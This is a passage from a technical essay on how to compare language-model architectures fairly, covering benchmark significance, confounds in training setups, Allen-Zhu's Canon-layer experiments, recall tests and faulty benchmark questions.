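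The main result is a gain of 2.1 to 2.3 points in the average of eight benchmarks, for models with 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Five of the eight are short multiple-choice tests. The table lists their gains for the 1B, 4B and 8B models in that order, and assumes each test has its standard number of questions. The third column is 1.96 times the standard error of one score, by the rule of thumb above. The last column is the largest share of questions that one version can get right and the other wrong if the gain is to be significant. That share is about *ng*²/3.84 for a gain *g* on *n* questions.

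| Benchmark | Gain (points) | Gain needed (points) | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.5 / 2.0 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 1.5 / 1.6 | 14% / 25% / 16% |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.1 / 2.2 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 2.8 / 2.8 | 13% / 15% / 10% |
| MMLU | 1.2 / 1.3 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 0.8 / 0.7 | 53% / 62% / 37% |
| HellaSwag | 0.4 / 0.7 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 4% / 13% / 9% |
| WinoGrande | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 2.7 / 2.6 / 2.6 | 0.5% / 0.5% / 0.8% |
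| Average of the five | 1.1 / 1.3 / 1.1 | 0.9 / 0.9 / 0.9 | – |

Four of the 15 individual gains are clearly significant by the rule of thumb: all three on MMLU and the 4B model's on ARC-Easy. The 8B model's gain on ARC-Easy is borderline. After Holm's correction for 15 comparisons, only the 1B and 4B models' gains on MMLU remain significant. The 1B model's gain is hard to interpret because its base score of 26.2% is close to chance, and a change in its bias toward certain answers could produce a gain of this size.

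The rule of thumb is probably too strict here. It assumes two separately trained models, but these are two versions of the same model and should disagree less often. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B disagreed on 15% of ARC-Challenge's questions and 5% of HellaSwag's. If ReFlux changes fewer answers than that, most of its gains on these two tests are significant. The WinoGrande gains amount to five or six questions out of 1,267, which is not convincing at any plausible rate of disagreement. The question-level results would settle which gains are significant.

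The average gain across the five tests exceeds its error for all three models, and all 15 individual gains are positive. Training noise is also less of a concern than usual, because the base model is the same with and without ReFlux and only the router could vary. Ye and colleagues retrained the 4B model's router with five different settings, using a less compute-intensive version of ReFlux. ARC-Challenge accuracy stayed between 57.4% and 58.2%, compared with 56.2% for the base model. ReFlux therefore probably gives a small real gain on short tests.

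But it is only about half the headline gain. The other three tests, on which the model writes its answers, contribute 64% to 70% of the total. They are GSM8K, which tests mathematics, and HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require combining facts from several passages. The gains on the last two are 4.1 to 5.1 points, which would be significant with as few as 600 questions each.

The table also includes a rival method, which reruns a group of middle layers without extra training. On the five short tests, ReFlux beats it by an average of 0.4 points for the 1B model, 0.7 for the 4B model and 0.6 for the 8B model. All three leads are below the 0.9 points that the rule of thumb requires, so the evidence that ReFlux is better comes mainly from the three tests with written answers.

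## Holding everything but the architecture equal

ReFlux was relatively easy to audit because the base model is the same with and without it. Architectures such as the Transformer and Mamba2 cannot share parameters, so researchers have to train each from scratch. Any other difference between the training runs then becomes part of the gap in their scores. To credit the gap to the architecture, researchers have to match the training data, the token budget, the parameter count and its split between parts of the network, the size of the memory, the tokenizer, the context length, the batch size and the amount of tuning.

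### Training data

Training data can matter far more than the architecture. Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) trained 8B Transformers of the same design on 1 trillion tokens each. In every run, 73% of the tokens came from the web collection under test and 27% from the same mix of code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia. The table shows the average score over ten multiple-choice tests, and the scores on four of them, for three of the collections.

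| Web collection | Average of ten | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 53.2% | 42.9% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 70.7% |
| DCLM | 57.0% | 53.4% | 44.1% | 47.0% | 76.3% |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 60.1% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 52.9% | 76.6% |

The averages differ by 6.9 points even though the architecture, size and token count are the same. That is more than eight times the typical 0.8-point lead of a new architecture. MMLU and CommonsenseQA account for about 60% of the difference. Part of it may come from familiarity with exams, since Nemotron-CC-HQ includes question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from web pages, some of them multiple-choice with lettered options. A model trained on these pairs probably learns the letter format sooner.

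Comparing released models from different developers cannot show which architecture is better. Su and colleagues trained an 8B Transformer on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B. Their model scored 70.3% on MMLU and Meta's scored 65.3%, although the two models' averages across ten tests differed by only 0.5 points. If one of them had been a linear model, a reader could easily have attributed the five-point gap to architecture.

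### Tokens, parameters and memory

The runs being compared need the same learning-rate schedule as well as the same number of training tokens. Training runs usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so a checkpoint saved at 1 trillion tokens in a longer run is not equivalent to a finished 1-trillion-token run. Rankings can change in this phase. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times while the learning rate falls.

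Two networks with the same number of parameters can also divide them differently. Each layer has a part that moves information between tokens, which is attention in a Transformer and the recurrent layer in a linear model. Most designs add an MLP, which processes each token separately. Allen-Zhu compares the default settings of three linear models. Here *d* is the network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token.

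| Default design | Recurrent layer | MLP | Memory per block at *d* = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 4d² parameters | 8d² parameters | 524,288 numbers |
| Gated DeltaNet | 6d² parameters | 6d² parameters | 786,432 numbers |
| Mamba2 | two layers per block | none | 1,048,576 numbers |

Gated DeltaNet has 50% more memory than GLA and 50% more parameters for writing and reading it. Mamba2 has twice as much memory as GLA. When a paper compares the designs at these settings, a lead over GLA may come from the extra resources rather than from a better rule for updating the memory.

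A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually fits more text into the token budget, but the network needs more parameters to represent the extra entries. At a width of 2,048, Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 entries takes about 394 million more parameters than Llama 2's 32,000. That is roughly 30% of a 1.3B model, so if two models of that size used these different tokenizers, one would have far fewer parameters for everything else.

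The context length is the longest stretch of text that a model processes at once during training. A model trained on 4,096 tokens may fail on a longer prompt because it never trained on one, and researchers could mistake this for a weakness of the architecture. With a fixed token budget, halving the batch size doubles the number of steps the optimiser takes, so changing the batch size can reverse a ranking. Wen and colleagues found that the optimiser Muon did better than Mars with batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while a rival benchmark with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens had the opposite result. They attribute the disagreement largely to the batch size.

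### Gains that shrink against a tuned baseline

Tuning effort is the hardest item to match because it involves so many choices. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists nine things to tune for a strong baseline. They include the learning rate, the schedule for raising and lowering it, the batch size, and the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. A new method looks better than it is if its developers tune these settings for it but leave the baseline at its defaults.

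Software defaults can also weaken a baseline. In spring 2025, the standard code library for GLA changed the scale of the random starting weights from 0.02 to 0.006. Allen-Zhu found that this hurt performance, and the maintainers restored the old value in May. Researchers who used the defaults in between would have compared their own designs with a weaker GLA.

Wen and colleagues measured how much a weak baseline can inflate the claimed speedups of new optimisers. The developers of many alternatives to AdamW, the standard optimiser, claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, measured by the number of tokens needed to reach the same loss. Several had tested against the same AdamW recipe for a model with about 100 million parameters. When Wen and colleagues tuned only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW became up to twice as fast.

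They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers by the same procedure. For each one, they varied one setting at a time, tried every value on a list, and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped. The best values differed considerably between optimisers. For example, AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1 and Lion with about 0.6, so giving both the same value would put one of them at a disadvantage.

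No other optimizer tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. The Soap paper, one of the few to tune its baseline separately, had claimed a speedup of 1.4, close to the measured value.

At 1.2 billion parameters, the gains did not appear in benchmark scores. After 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten tests, Muon 66.98%, and NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, 66.70%. COPA, which has only 100 questions, accounts for 0.40 of the 0.45 points between AdamW and NAdamW. A small benefit is still possible, because a 10% saving in tokens would probably change the average by too little to detect.

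Careful tuning does not make a comparison fair if another factor differs. The developers of the optimiser Sophia had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text. According to Wen and colleagues, this made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than with proper shuffling. With shuffled text, Sophia gave no significant speedup for models below 500 million parameters.

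### One shared recipe or separate tuning

Architecture researchers have often done the opposite and given every model the same settings. In the best-known study of this kind, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 variants of the Transformer in one codebase at Google. Where possible, they kept either the parameter count or the computation of each variant close to that of the baseline, which had 223 million parameters. They pretrained every variant on the same web text and then fine-tuned it on several language tasks.

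Most variants brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that did were mostly small changes, such as a different activation function in the MLP, or designs that used more parameters or computation. The remaining improvements came from designs invented in the codebase used for the comparison, which suggests that a design's benefit can depend on the software and settings in which its inventors developed it. To check for mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the creators of 12 techniques to review the code. All six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

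The researchers argue that a useful change should work without special tuning. They tested this on the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its loss early in training was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. They tried 25 configurations, and only two improved on the starting point. The best reached 2.265, closing about 60% of the gap. But the two successful configurations reduced the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and made the model slightly larger, so they partly replaced the design instead of tuning it.

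Two of the changes that helped in the matched comparison are now standard in open models such as Llama. SwiGLU, an MLP in which one branch controls the other, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation, lowered it from the same baseline to 1.821.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer modifications. They trained 19 variants and a baseline with 1.2 billion parameters on the same 23 billion tokens in the same order, and compared their average scores on 12 tests. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.21 points across three baseline runs with different seeds. Seven variants were within two standard deviations of the baseline's average, six were above that range and six were below it. Two of the six improvements remained significant after a correction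 for multiple comparisons.

Even this result is too favourable to the new designs, because it treats the noise as known when it was estimated from only three runs. By a standard t-test, a single run would have to be about five standard deviations from the average of three baseline runs to differ significantly, and the best variant was 4.5 above it. That variant, Softpick, sets attention weights to zero if they are below the level of equal attention to every token. In a further comparison with three runs each, it led the baseline by 0.9 points with a p-value of 0.005. Holm's method, which corrects for testing many variants, would require a p-value below 0.0026 for the best of 19, so the study does not establish that Softpick helps, although it may well do so.

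The second improvement, HybridNorm, changes where the network normalises its values. At 3 billion parameters, its training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 in all three runs. The researchers count this as a failure to scale up, but a lower learning rate might have prevented it. Because of the shared code, Zhao and colleagues also had to implement another design, HyperConnections, without part of its original wiring.

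Training both architectures with the same recipe tests whether a change helps when added to an existing model with nothing else adjusted, while tuning the recipe separately for each tests how good each design can become. A shared recipe often favours the established architecture, because researchers developed the recipe for it. Tuning both equally is a fairer way to test whether one architecture is better than the other, but it multiplies the number of training runs.

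### Allen-Zhu's 64 training runs

Part 4.2 is the most thorough attempt so far to meet these conditions in models with billions of parameters. Allen-Zhu trained Transformers and three kinds of linear model on Nemotron-CC-HQ, the best of Nvidia's three collections. Of the 64 runs, 16 trained Transformers and 48 trained linear models. The final runs took about 1.2 million GPU-hours.

Allen-Zhu first searched a wide range of learning rates, then trained each model in full at the two or three best. All models used the same corpus, random seed and evaluation software. Models of the same size also had the same tokenizer, number of layers and width. The table shows the remaining settings for the runs on 1 trillion tokens. Where a cell has two values, the first is for Transformers and the second for linear models.

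| Setting | 1.3B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 26 | 32 |
| Width | 2,048 | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Vocabulary | 32,000 | 32,000 | 128,256 |
| Parameters per layer, attention and MLP (Transformers) | 4d² + 8d² | 4d² + 8d² | 2.5d² + 10.5d² |
| Parameters per layer, recurrent layer and MLP (linear models) | 6d² + 6d² | 6d² + 6d² | 6d² + 7d² |
| Context length in training | 4,096 / 16,384 | 4,096 / 12,288 | 4,096 / 4,096 |
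| Training steps | 240,000 / 480,000 | 160,000 / 320,000 | 160,000 / 480,000 |
| Learning rates per model | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 |

The three linear models are matched more closely with each other than with the Transformers. They have the same parameter split, memory (256*d numbers per layer), context length and number of steps. With one known exception, they also trained on the same batches in the same order. To match the models this closely, Allen-Zhu had to give Mamba2 an MLP and remove half of its recurrent layers.

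Allen-Zhu also changed GLA and Gated DeltaNet. Both have an output gate, which scales each value that the recurrent layer passes on. The gate's matrix took a third of the layer's parameters, about 1.07 billion in an 8B model. Allen-Zhu replaced it with the product of two thin matrices with 6.55 million parameters in total, and used the freed parameters in the rest of the layer. The improved versions are GLA5 and GDN2.

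The Transformer baseline appears strong. The 8B version averages about 62.6% on the ten tests in Nvidia's table, 2.5 points more than Nvidia's Transformer, which had the same data and budget. The baseline's score comes from Allen-Zhu's evaluation and the other from Nvidia's, because Nvidia's models are not available. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower in Allen-Zhu's evaluation (63.2%) than in Nvidia's (64.2%), so the difference in method probably does not explain the lead.

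### Canon layers

The main design under test is the Canon layer. In ordinary attention, a token obtains even its immediate neighbour's information by searching the whole text. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, and the model should predict "B". The first "A" cannot look ahead to see what follows it, so one layer has to copy "A" into the position of its neighbour "B". A later layer can then match the second "A" to that position and find "B". A Canon layer performs the first step directly:

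$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}$$

Here *h*ₜ is the list of numbers that represents token *t*, each *w* is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The Transformers have Canon layers at four places in each layer, and these increase the number of parameters by at most 0.15%. The linear models already have a similar step at one of these places, a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, so Allen-Zhu kept it and added Canon layers at the other three.

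The table shows the average accuracy over 13 tests at 1 trillion tokens. Each test counts with the model's best learning rate.

| Model | 1.3B | 1.3B with Canon | 3B | 3B with Canon | 8B | 8B with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7% | 58.9% | 62.3% | 63.8% | 66.9% | 67.7% |
| Mamba2 | 58.1% | 58.1% | 62.4% | 63.6% | 67.3% | 67.2% |
| GLA5 | 56.9% | 59.7% | 63.0% | 64.2% | 67.6% | 68.0% |
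| GDN2 | 58.0% | 59.4% | 63.7% | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.2% |

Canon layers add 0.8 to 1.5 points for the Transformers and 1.3 to 2.9 points on MMLU. The 1.3B Transformer with Canon layers scored 58.9%, compared with 57.7% for a plain one trained on twice as many tokens. The earlier comparison of individual runs showed that choosing the best learning rate does not explain the gain.

The comparison matches tokens rather than training time. The first implementation of Canon layers made each step about 13% slower, so using about 30% fewer tokens at 8B would shorten training by only about 20%. A later, more efficient version slowed a 4B model by 2% to 3%.

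### Crediting a gain to the wrong component

GDN2 differs from GLA5 mainly in using the delta rule, a method that writes corrections to its memory. Without Canon layers, GDN2 leads by 1.1 points at 1.3B, 0.7 at 3B and 0.4 at 8B. With them, it trails by 0.3 points at 1.3B, ties at 3B and leads by 0.2 at 8B.

From the first comparison alone, one would attribute up to 1.1 points to the delta rule. Allen-Zhu argues that the rule mostly makes the last few tokens easier to retrieve, and that Canon layers do this more simply. At 1.3B, adding Canon layers improves GLA5 by 2.8 points and GDN2 by 1.4, as one would expect if GDN2 already had part of the benefit. At every size, GLA5's gain is at least as large as GDN2's original lead.

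A secondary component of a design can cause the same confusion. Mamba2 has always included a short convolution, while the original GLA did not. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu removed the convolution from Mamba2, and its results fell to about GLA's level, both on artificial tasks and in models trained on 100 billion tokens. An earlier comparison of the two designs therefore partly measured the effect of the convolution.

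The training losses also support the explanation. GLA5's loss stays above GDN2's at every size without Canon layers, but nearly matches it when both have them. Allen-Zhu also notes that the small rises and falls of the two curves line up. This is weaker evidence, because the models saw the same batches in the same order, so their losses would have risen on the same difficult batches anyway.

The averages show a near-tie, but with Canon layers GDN2 still leads GLA5 on MMLU by 1.3 points at 3B and 1.0 at 8B, although it trails by 0.4 at 1.3B. These gaps are large for a test with 14,042 questions, but smaller than the 2 to 3 points by which MMLU scores moved between checkpoints in these runs. The results show that most of the delta rule's advantage on these tests depends on what the rival model lacks. They don't show that the rule has no other benefit, because two useful components can overlap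 in their effect on scores without doing the same thing inside the network.

### Why the designs looked equal at 100 billion tokens

The earlier runs on 100 billion tokens in Part 4.1 showed no clear gain from Canon layers for Transformers, and most linear models with Canon layers scored within the range of variation between seeds. Allen-Zhu concludes that these results are not evidence against Canon layers, because the experiment was not sensitive enough to detect the gain.

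Noise alone may not explain the earlier result. Zhao and colleagues' baseline models were of similar size and were trained on even fewer tokens, yet their 12-test average varied by only 0.21 points between seeds. If Canon layers had added 1.2 points at 100 billion tokens, as they do at 1 trillion, an average over many tests would probably have shown it. The benefit therefore seems to have been smaller at 100 billion tokens, so the short runs could not have predicted its later size with any number of seeds.

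It is unclear why the benefit grew. Besides training on more tokens and better data, the later study used batches about 20 times larger for the 1.3B Transformers and replaced GLA and Gated DeltaNet with GLA5 and GDN2. A direct test would repeat the 100-billion-token runs on Nemotron-CC-HQ with the later settings.

### Weaknesses of the 64-run study

The lack of repeated seeds matters most for the smallest gaps. If an average over 13 tests varied as little as in Zhao and colleagues' models, the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. That would make GDN2's original lead of 1.1 points at 1.3B clear, but not its lead of 0.4 at 8B. The evidence that Canon layers erase the lead therefore comes mainly from the two smaller sizes.

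Allen-Zhu also tuned less than Wen and colleagues, varying the learning rate and mostly setting the weight decay in inverse proportion to it, whereas they tuned eight settings for AdamW. The published runs use only two learning rates, so the better one is always at the edge of the range. Only the earlier, unpublished search can show whether a higher or lower rate would have worked better.

The Transformers and the linear models are not matched closely enough to rank them by a fraction of a point. The linear models trained for two to three times as many steps. At 1.3B and 3B, they also trained on longer contexts and were tried with a third learning rate. These differences could have contributed to GLA5's small lead over the Transformer when both have Canon layers. They should have helped the linear models, so they do not weaken the finding that those models are worse at retrieving facts from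 their input.

Strict alignment can put a design at a disadvantage. Mamba2's developers chose a network with no MLPs and twice as many layers as the aligned version, which has half the memory. Allen-Zhu limits the conclusions about Mamba2 to the aligned version. GLA and Gated DeltaNet, in contrast, received new output gates. Allen-Zhu used about 1 million GPU-hours to develop these designs and the alignment rules, nearly as much as for the 64 final runs, and did not report the 1–3B tests in which GLA5 and GDN2 beat the originals. GLA5 with Canon layers beats Mamba2 with Canon layers by 0.6 to 1.6 points, but this compares an improved design with one rearranged to fit the alignment rules.

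The Transformer comparison has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The models with Canon layers also apply rotary position encoding, the usual way to give attention each token's position, to only a quarter of the dimensions. The runs cannot separate the effects of the two changes, so the gain can be attributed only to the combination.

Allen-Zhu invented Canon layers and tested them without an independent team. An author in that position can favour the new design in many ways that don't show in the final table. Several facts count against such a bias. The baseline beat Nvidia's model on the same data, the models with and without Canon layers used the same learning rates, and results on the artificial tasks in Part 4.1 had predicted that GLA with Canon layers would match Gated DeltaNet. Allen-Zhu also published the training recipes, the evaluation results and the 16 Transformer models. The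 48 linear models are not public, so checking those comparisons question by question requires training the models again.

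## Differences that equal scores can hide

Matching two models' data, size and tuning makes it easier to attribute a gap in their scores to architecture, but the scores still reflect only what the tests measure. Short multiple-choice benchmarks draw mostly on stored knowledge and need little recall from the prompt, so two architectures can score the same while differing widely in how well they use their input.

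### Finding a birth year in the prompt

In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu tested whether a model can look up a fact that its prompt states. Each prompt has five sentences giving the birth years of five people with random names. The software scatters them, in order, through a chosen amount of unrelated Wikipedia text and then asks for the first person's year:

```
Ann Lee was born in the year of 1987.
(unrelated text)
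Carl Novak was born in the year of 1962.
(three more people, with unrelated text in between)
Answer me: Ann Lee was born in the year of
```

The five years are all different and lie between 1950 and 2009. The model writes up to ten tokens, and the answer counts as correct if they contain the right year. Picking a year at random would score 20%. The question is about the first person because a model could get the last person's year right by copying the year closest to the question, without matching the name.

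The table shows the accuracy of the 8B models, with 1,000 prompts at each length.

| Unrelated text | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 tokens | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 tokens | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.6% (with Canon layers) | at most 50.2% |

Without unrelated text every model can do the task, so the later errors come from the background.

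Two 8B models with Canon layers and the same learning rate have similar suite averages, 67.9% for GDN2 and 67.1% for the Transformer. With 2,000 tokens of background, however, GDN2 gives the right year 68.2% of the time and the Transformer 98.2%. The standard error of this 30-point gap is about 1.5 points, so the choice of prompts cannot explain it. Seed noise is also unlikely to explain it, because the weaker Transformer beat the best linear model at all three sizes and at every background length up to 4,000 tokens.

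Allen-Zhu suggests that linear models trail Transformers on this task because they have difficulty learning what to keep. The question comes last, so a linear model has to hold the five facts in memory while it reads other text, whereas a Transformer keeps every token. Memory size is probably not the cause, since each layer of an 8B linear model stores about a million numbers, far more than five names and years need. If Allen-Zhu is right, much longer training or better data might close the gap.

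The delta rule, which GDN2 has and GLA5 lacks, gave no consistent advantage. With Canon layers and 2,000 tokens of background, GDN2 scored 47.9% at 1.3B, 54.9% at 3B and 68.2% at 8B, while GLA5 scored 48.3%, 71.4% and 66.6%. GLA5's drop from 3B to 8B may be noise, or the 3B model may have scored higher because it trained on longer contexts.

The Transformers' advantage also has a limit. With 5,000 tokens of background, more than fit in any of their training inputs, the Transformers without Canon layers scored between 0.0% and 2.6%, below the best linear models.

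### Other tests of recall

Existing recall tests vary widely in how well they detect this weakness. The next table shows 8B models from the same study, all with Canon layers except the plain Transformer. JRT (Just Read Twice) is the average of 12 scores on questions about a passage, with prompts of at most 2,048 tokens. BabiLong hides the facts needed to answer simple questions in up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, here from Wikipedia, so lower is better.

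| Model | 13-test average | JRT | BabiLong | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, plain | 66.9% | 64.7% | 51.3% | 9.60 |
| Transformer | 67.7% | 64.8% | 55.3% | 9.19 |
| Mamba2 | 67.2% | 60.4% | 42.3% | 9.32 |
| GLA5 | 68.0% | 61.7% | 42.2% | 9.22 |
| GDN2 | 68.2% | 62.1% | 44.8% | 9.20 |

Both Transformers beat all three linear models on JRT and BabiLong, although two of the linear models have the highest suite averages. The linear models' weakness on these two tasks doesn't show in perplexity either, since all three have lower perplexity than the plain Transformer.

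The popular needle-in-a-haystack test almost completely misses the weakness. In this test, a model must retrieve a "special magic number" from one artificial sentence hidden in filler text. With 500 tokens of text, every model in the study scored at least 99.4%. Two of the 8B linear models scored 100% on one version with 8,000 tokens, twice their training length. Allen-Zhu argues that the odd sentence is easy to keep in memory because it stands out, while a birth year blends into the surrounding text. A linear model's perfect score on this test is therefore weak evidence that it can recall ordinary facts.

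Nvidia's *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* found a similar weakness with different models and data. The prompt is a phone book of random names and numbers, followed by two solved examples and a request for one person's number. The 8B Transformer answered almost perfectly for phone books up to its training length of 4,096 tokens, but Mamba and Mamba2 began to fail at about 500. Their wrong answers often had several digits right, so they had stored an approximate version of each entry. Naming the person before the phone book helped, but accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens.

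Training Mamba2 on 3.5 trillion tokens instead of 1.1 trillion nearly closed its gap with the Transformer on five-shot MMLU but did not fix its phone-book failures. After the longer training, Mamba2 led the Transformer by 2.5 points on the average of WinoGrande, PIQA, HellaSwag and the two ARC tests.

The wider set of 12 common tasks contained only a hint of the problem. Mamba2 trailed the Transformer on five-shot MMLU, RACE (by 1.8 points) and SQuAD (by 1.5 points), which all have longer prompts. But it led by six points on PubMedQA, which also supplies a text, so these results were not enough to diagnose the weakness.

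The hybrid averaged only 1.1 points more than Mamba2 on the same tasks, but after further training on long texts, it looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. The averages alone don't show how much better the hybrid was at recall.

### Two steps of reasoning

Allen-Zhu's second test adds one step to the birth-year question:

```
Ann Lee was born in the year of 1987.
Carl Novak was born in the year of 1962.
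Mia Torres was born in the year of 1975.
Tom Hale was born in the same year as Carl Novak.
Eve Stone was born in the same year as Mia Torres.
Sam Reed was born in the same year as Ann Lee.
Answer me: Tom Hale was born in the year of
```

The model has to connect Tom Hale to Carl Novak and then find Novak's year, without writing down the intermediate step. A short instruction at the start of the real prompt explains the two kinds of sentence. Random guessing among the three years scores 33.3% on average.

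Even with no background text, every model except the 8B Transformers scored within five points of guessing. The 8B Transformers reached about 50%, the score a model would get by solving a quarter of the questions and guessing on the rest. Most of that advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of background. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made no noticeable difference, and none of the hybrids Allen-Zhu tried became reliable.

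Equal scores on this test don't show which architecture is better at two-step reasoning. With 1,000 prompts, two models that both guess will often differ by two points and occasionally by four, and a ranking based on those differences would be random. Allen-Zhu concludes that any benchmark comparison among these models involves almost no two-step reasoning, whatever the benchmark is supposed to test. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the test covers only relations stated in the prompt, not facts a model has stored.

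Differences do appear when researchers train small models directly on such problems. In one artificial task from Part 4.1, the model must follow a chain of links from one item to the next. A Transformer with Canon layers quickly became almost perfect, while the linear models with Canon layers struggled to reach 99% on chains of one or two links. These models have fewer than 100 million parameters, and a run costs 100 to 1,000 times less than the large runs. The task shows how readily an architecture learns a skill from plentiful examples, which may differ from what it learns from web text.

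### Short scores and later training on long texts

Developers usually pretrain on fairly short contexts, then extend them by adjusting how the model encodes positions and training it further on long texts. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores before this extension predict performance after it. They trained 26 Transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, then extended each with 10 billion tokens in 64,000-token contexts.

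The models differed in four design choices, all taken from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families:

- how the network normalises its values, including an extra normalisation of queries and keys;
- whether several queries share one key and value, which saves memory;
- whether three of every four attention layers see only the last 4,096 tokens;
- whether pretraining uses contexts of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

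After the extension, scores on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at 32,000 tokens. The average score on 16 short benchmarks before the extension explained only 17% of this variation (R² = 0.17). The training loss explained 29%, and even an 8,000-token version of HELMET explained only 32%.

The models' scores on the short tests were very close together, so much of the spread between them may have been noise, which would not predict later results. The result shows that two similar designs can tie on these tests and later differ by more than 20 points, but short tests may still distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

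Some design choices lowered scores much more in combination than alone. Limiting most attention layers to recent tokens lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without shared keys and values, and by nine points on average in models with them. Longer extension training did not remove the differences between designs. After 50 billion tokens, the worst design still scored lower than the Llama 3 design did after one billion.

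Equal scores can also hide an advantage for the new architecture. *The Extender* (2026) reports that its design performs about the same as a Transformer on short tasks but somewhat better on RULER, a set of recall tasks, at lengths from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Training on longer documents narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### What the short tests do measure

Storing knowledge in parameters is useful, and linear models may be better at it than Transformers. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu trained small models on invented biographies of 50,000 to 2 million people and measured how many bits of factual information each model could reproduce per parameter. With Canon layers, linear models stored about 40% more than Transformers. On the reasoning tasks, Transformers handled reasoning chains two to four times as long as linear models did.

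Results on real text show the same pattern, but with smaller leads. With Canon layers, the 8B GDN2 scored 64.0% on MMLU and the Transformer 62.4%. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts without supplying a source, Nvidia's Mamba2 scored 17.2% and its Transformer 15.2%. However, Nvidia's models scored almost the same on MMLU in the cloze format. The biographies may also exaggerate the difference, because each appeared only 100 times in training, which favours models that memorise quickly.

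A lead on MMLU is more relevant to someone who wants a small model that knows many facts than to someone who wants a model that answers questions about a document. Allen-Zhu suggests that hybrid models succeed because their linear layers supply the knowledge and attention supplies the recall, but has not yet tested this by varying the share of attention layers and measuring recall.

### Wrong and ambiguous questions

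The tests also contain faulty questions. Gema, Ong Jun Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. More than 9% of these 5,700 questions were faulty. After adjusting for subject size, the researchers estimate that 6.49% of the full test, or about 910 questions, is faulty. Averaging scores over subjects, as OLMES does, gives the faulty questions more weight than averaging over questions.

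The faults include wrong answer keys, questions with no correct option or more than one, and missing information. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. The key for a logic question marks one of two equivalent formulas correct and the other wrong. Virology is the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions checked and a wrong key in 33%.

The effect on a comparison depends on how the two models do on the faulty questions. If these make up a share *f* of the test, the measured gap is

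$$g = (1-f)\,g_{\text{sound}} + f\,g_{\text{faulty}}$$

where the two terms on the right contain the gap on the sound questions and the gap on the faulty ones. With *f* = 0.065 and two models that do equally well on the faulty questions, a true gap of 2 points becomes 1.87. To shift the result by half a point, the models would have to differ by nearly eight points on the faulty questions alone. Answers to faulty questions are also more erratic. If both models effectively guess on them, the paired error on MMLU rises by about 3%.

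For two architectures trained on the same data, faulty questions mostly add a little noise and shrink the gap slightly. A wrong answer key penalises the model that knows the right answer, but wrong keys are too few to reverse a clear lead. Memorisation could bias the comparison if one architecture is better at remembering wrong keys it saw in training. Gema and colleagues suspect that some models memorised such keys, because they did as well on the faulty questions in law and logic as on the sound ones.

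The same study reports that removing faulty questions changes model rankings. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rises from 16th place to first. This reordering is mostly a small-sample effect, because only about 43 of the 100 virology questions remain after the removal, and the difference between 93% in first place and 91% in fifth is a single question.

HellaSwag has more faults. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label all 10,042 validation questions, and checked a sample against human judgements. The model labelled 8.0% of the questions as having more than one correct ending and 1.1% as having a wrong ending marked as the best. It found language errors in 30.9% of the scene descriptions and, in 68.6% of the questions, in at least one wrong ending. Edwin Chen had earlier checked 300 questions and found errors in 36%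 of them.

Questions with several good endings mostly add noise, because the choice between them is arbitrary. But language errors in the wrong endings make the right one easier to spot.

### Answers that need no question

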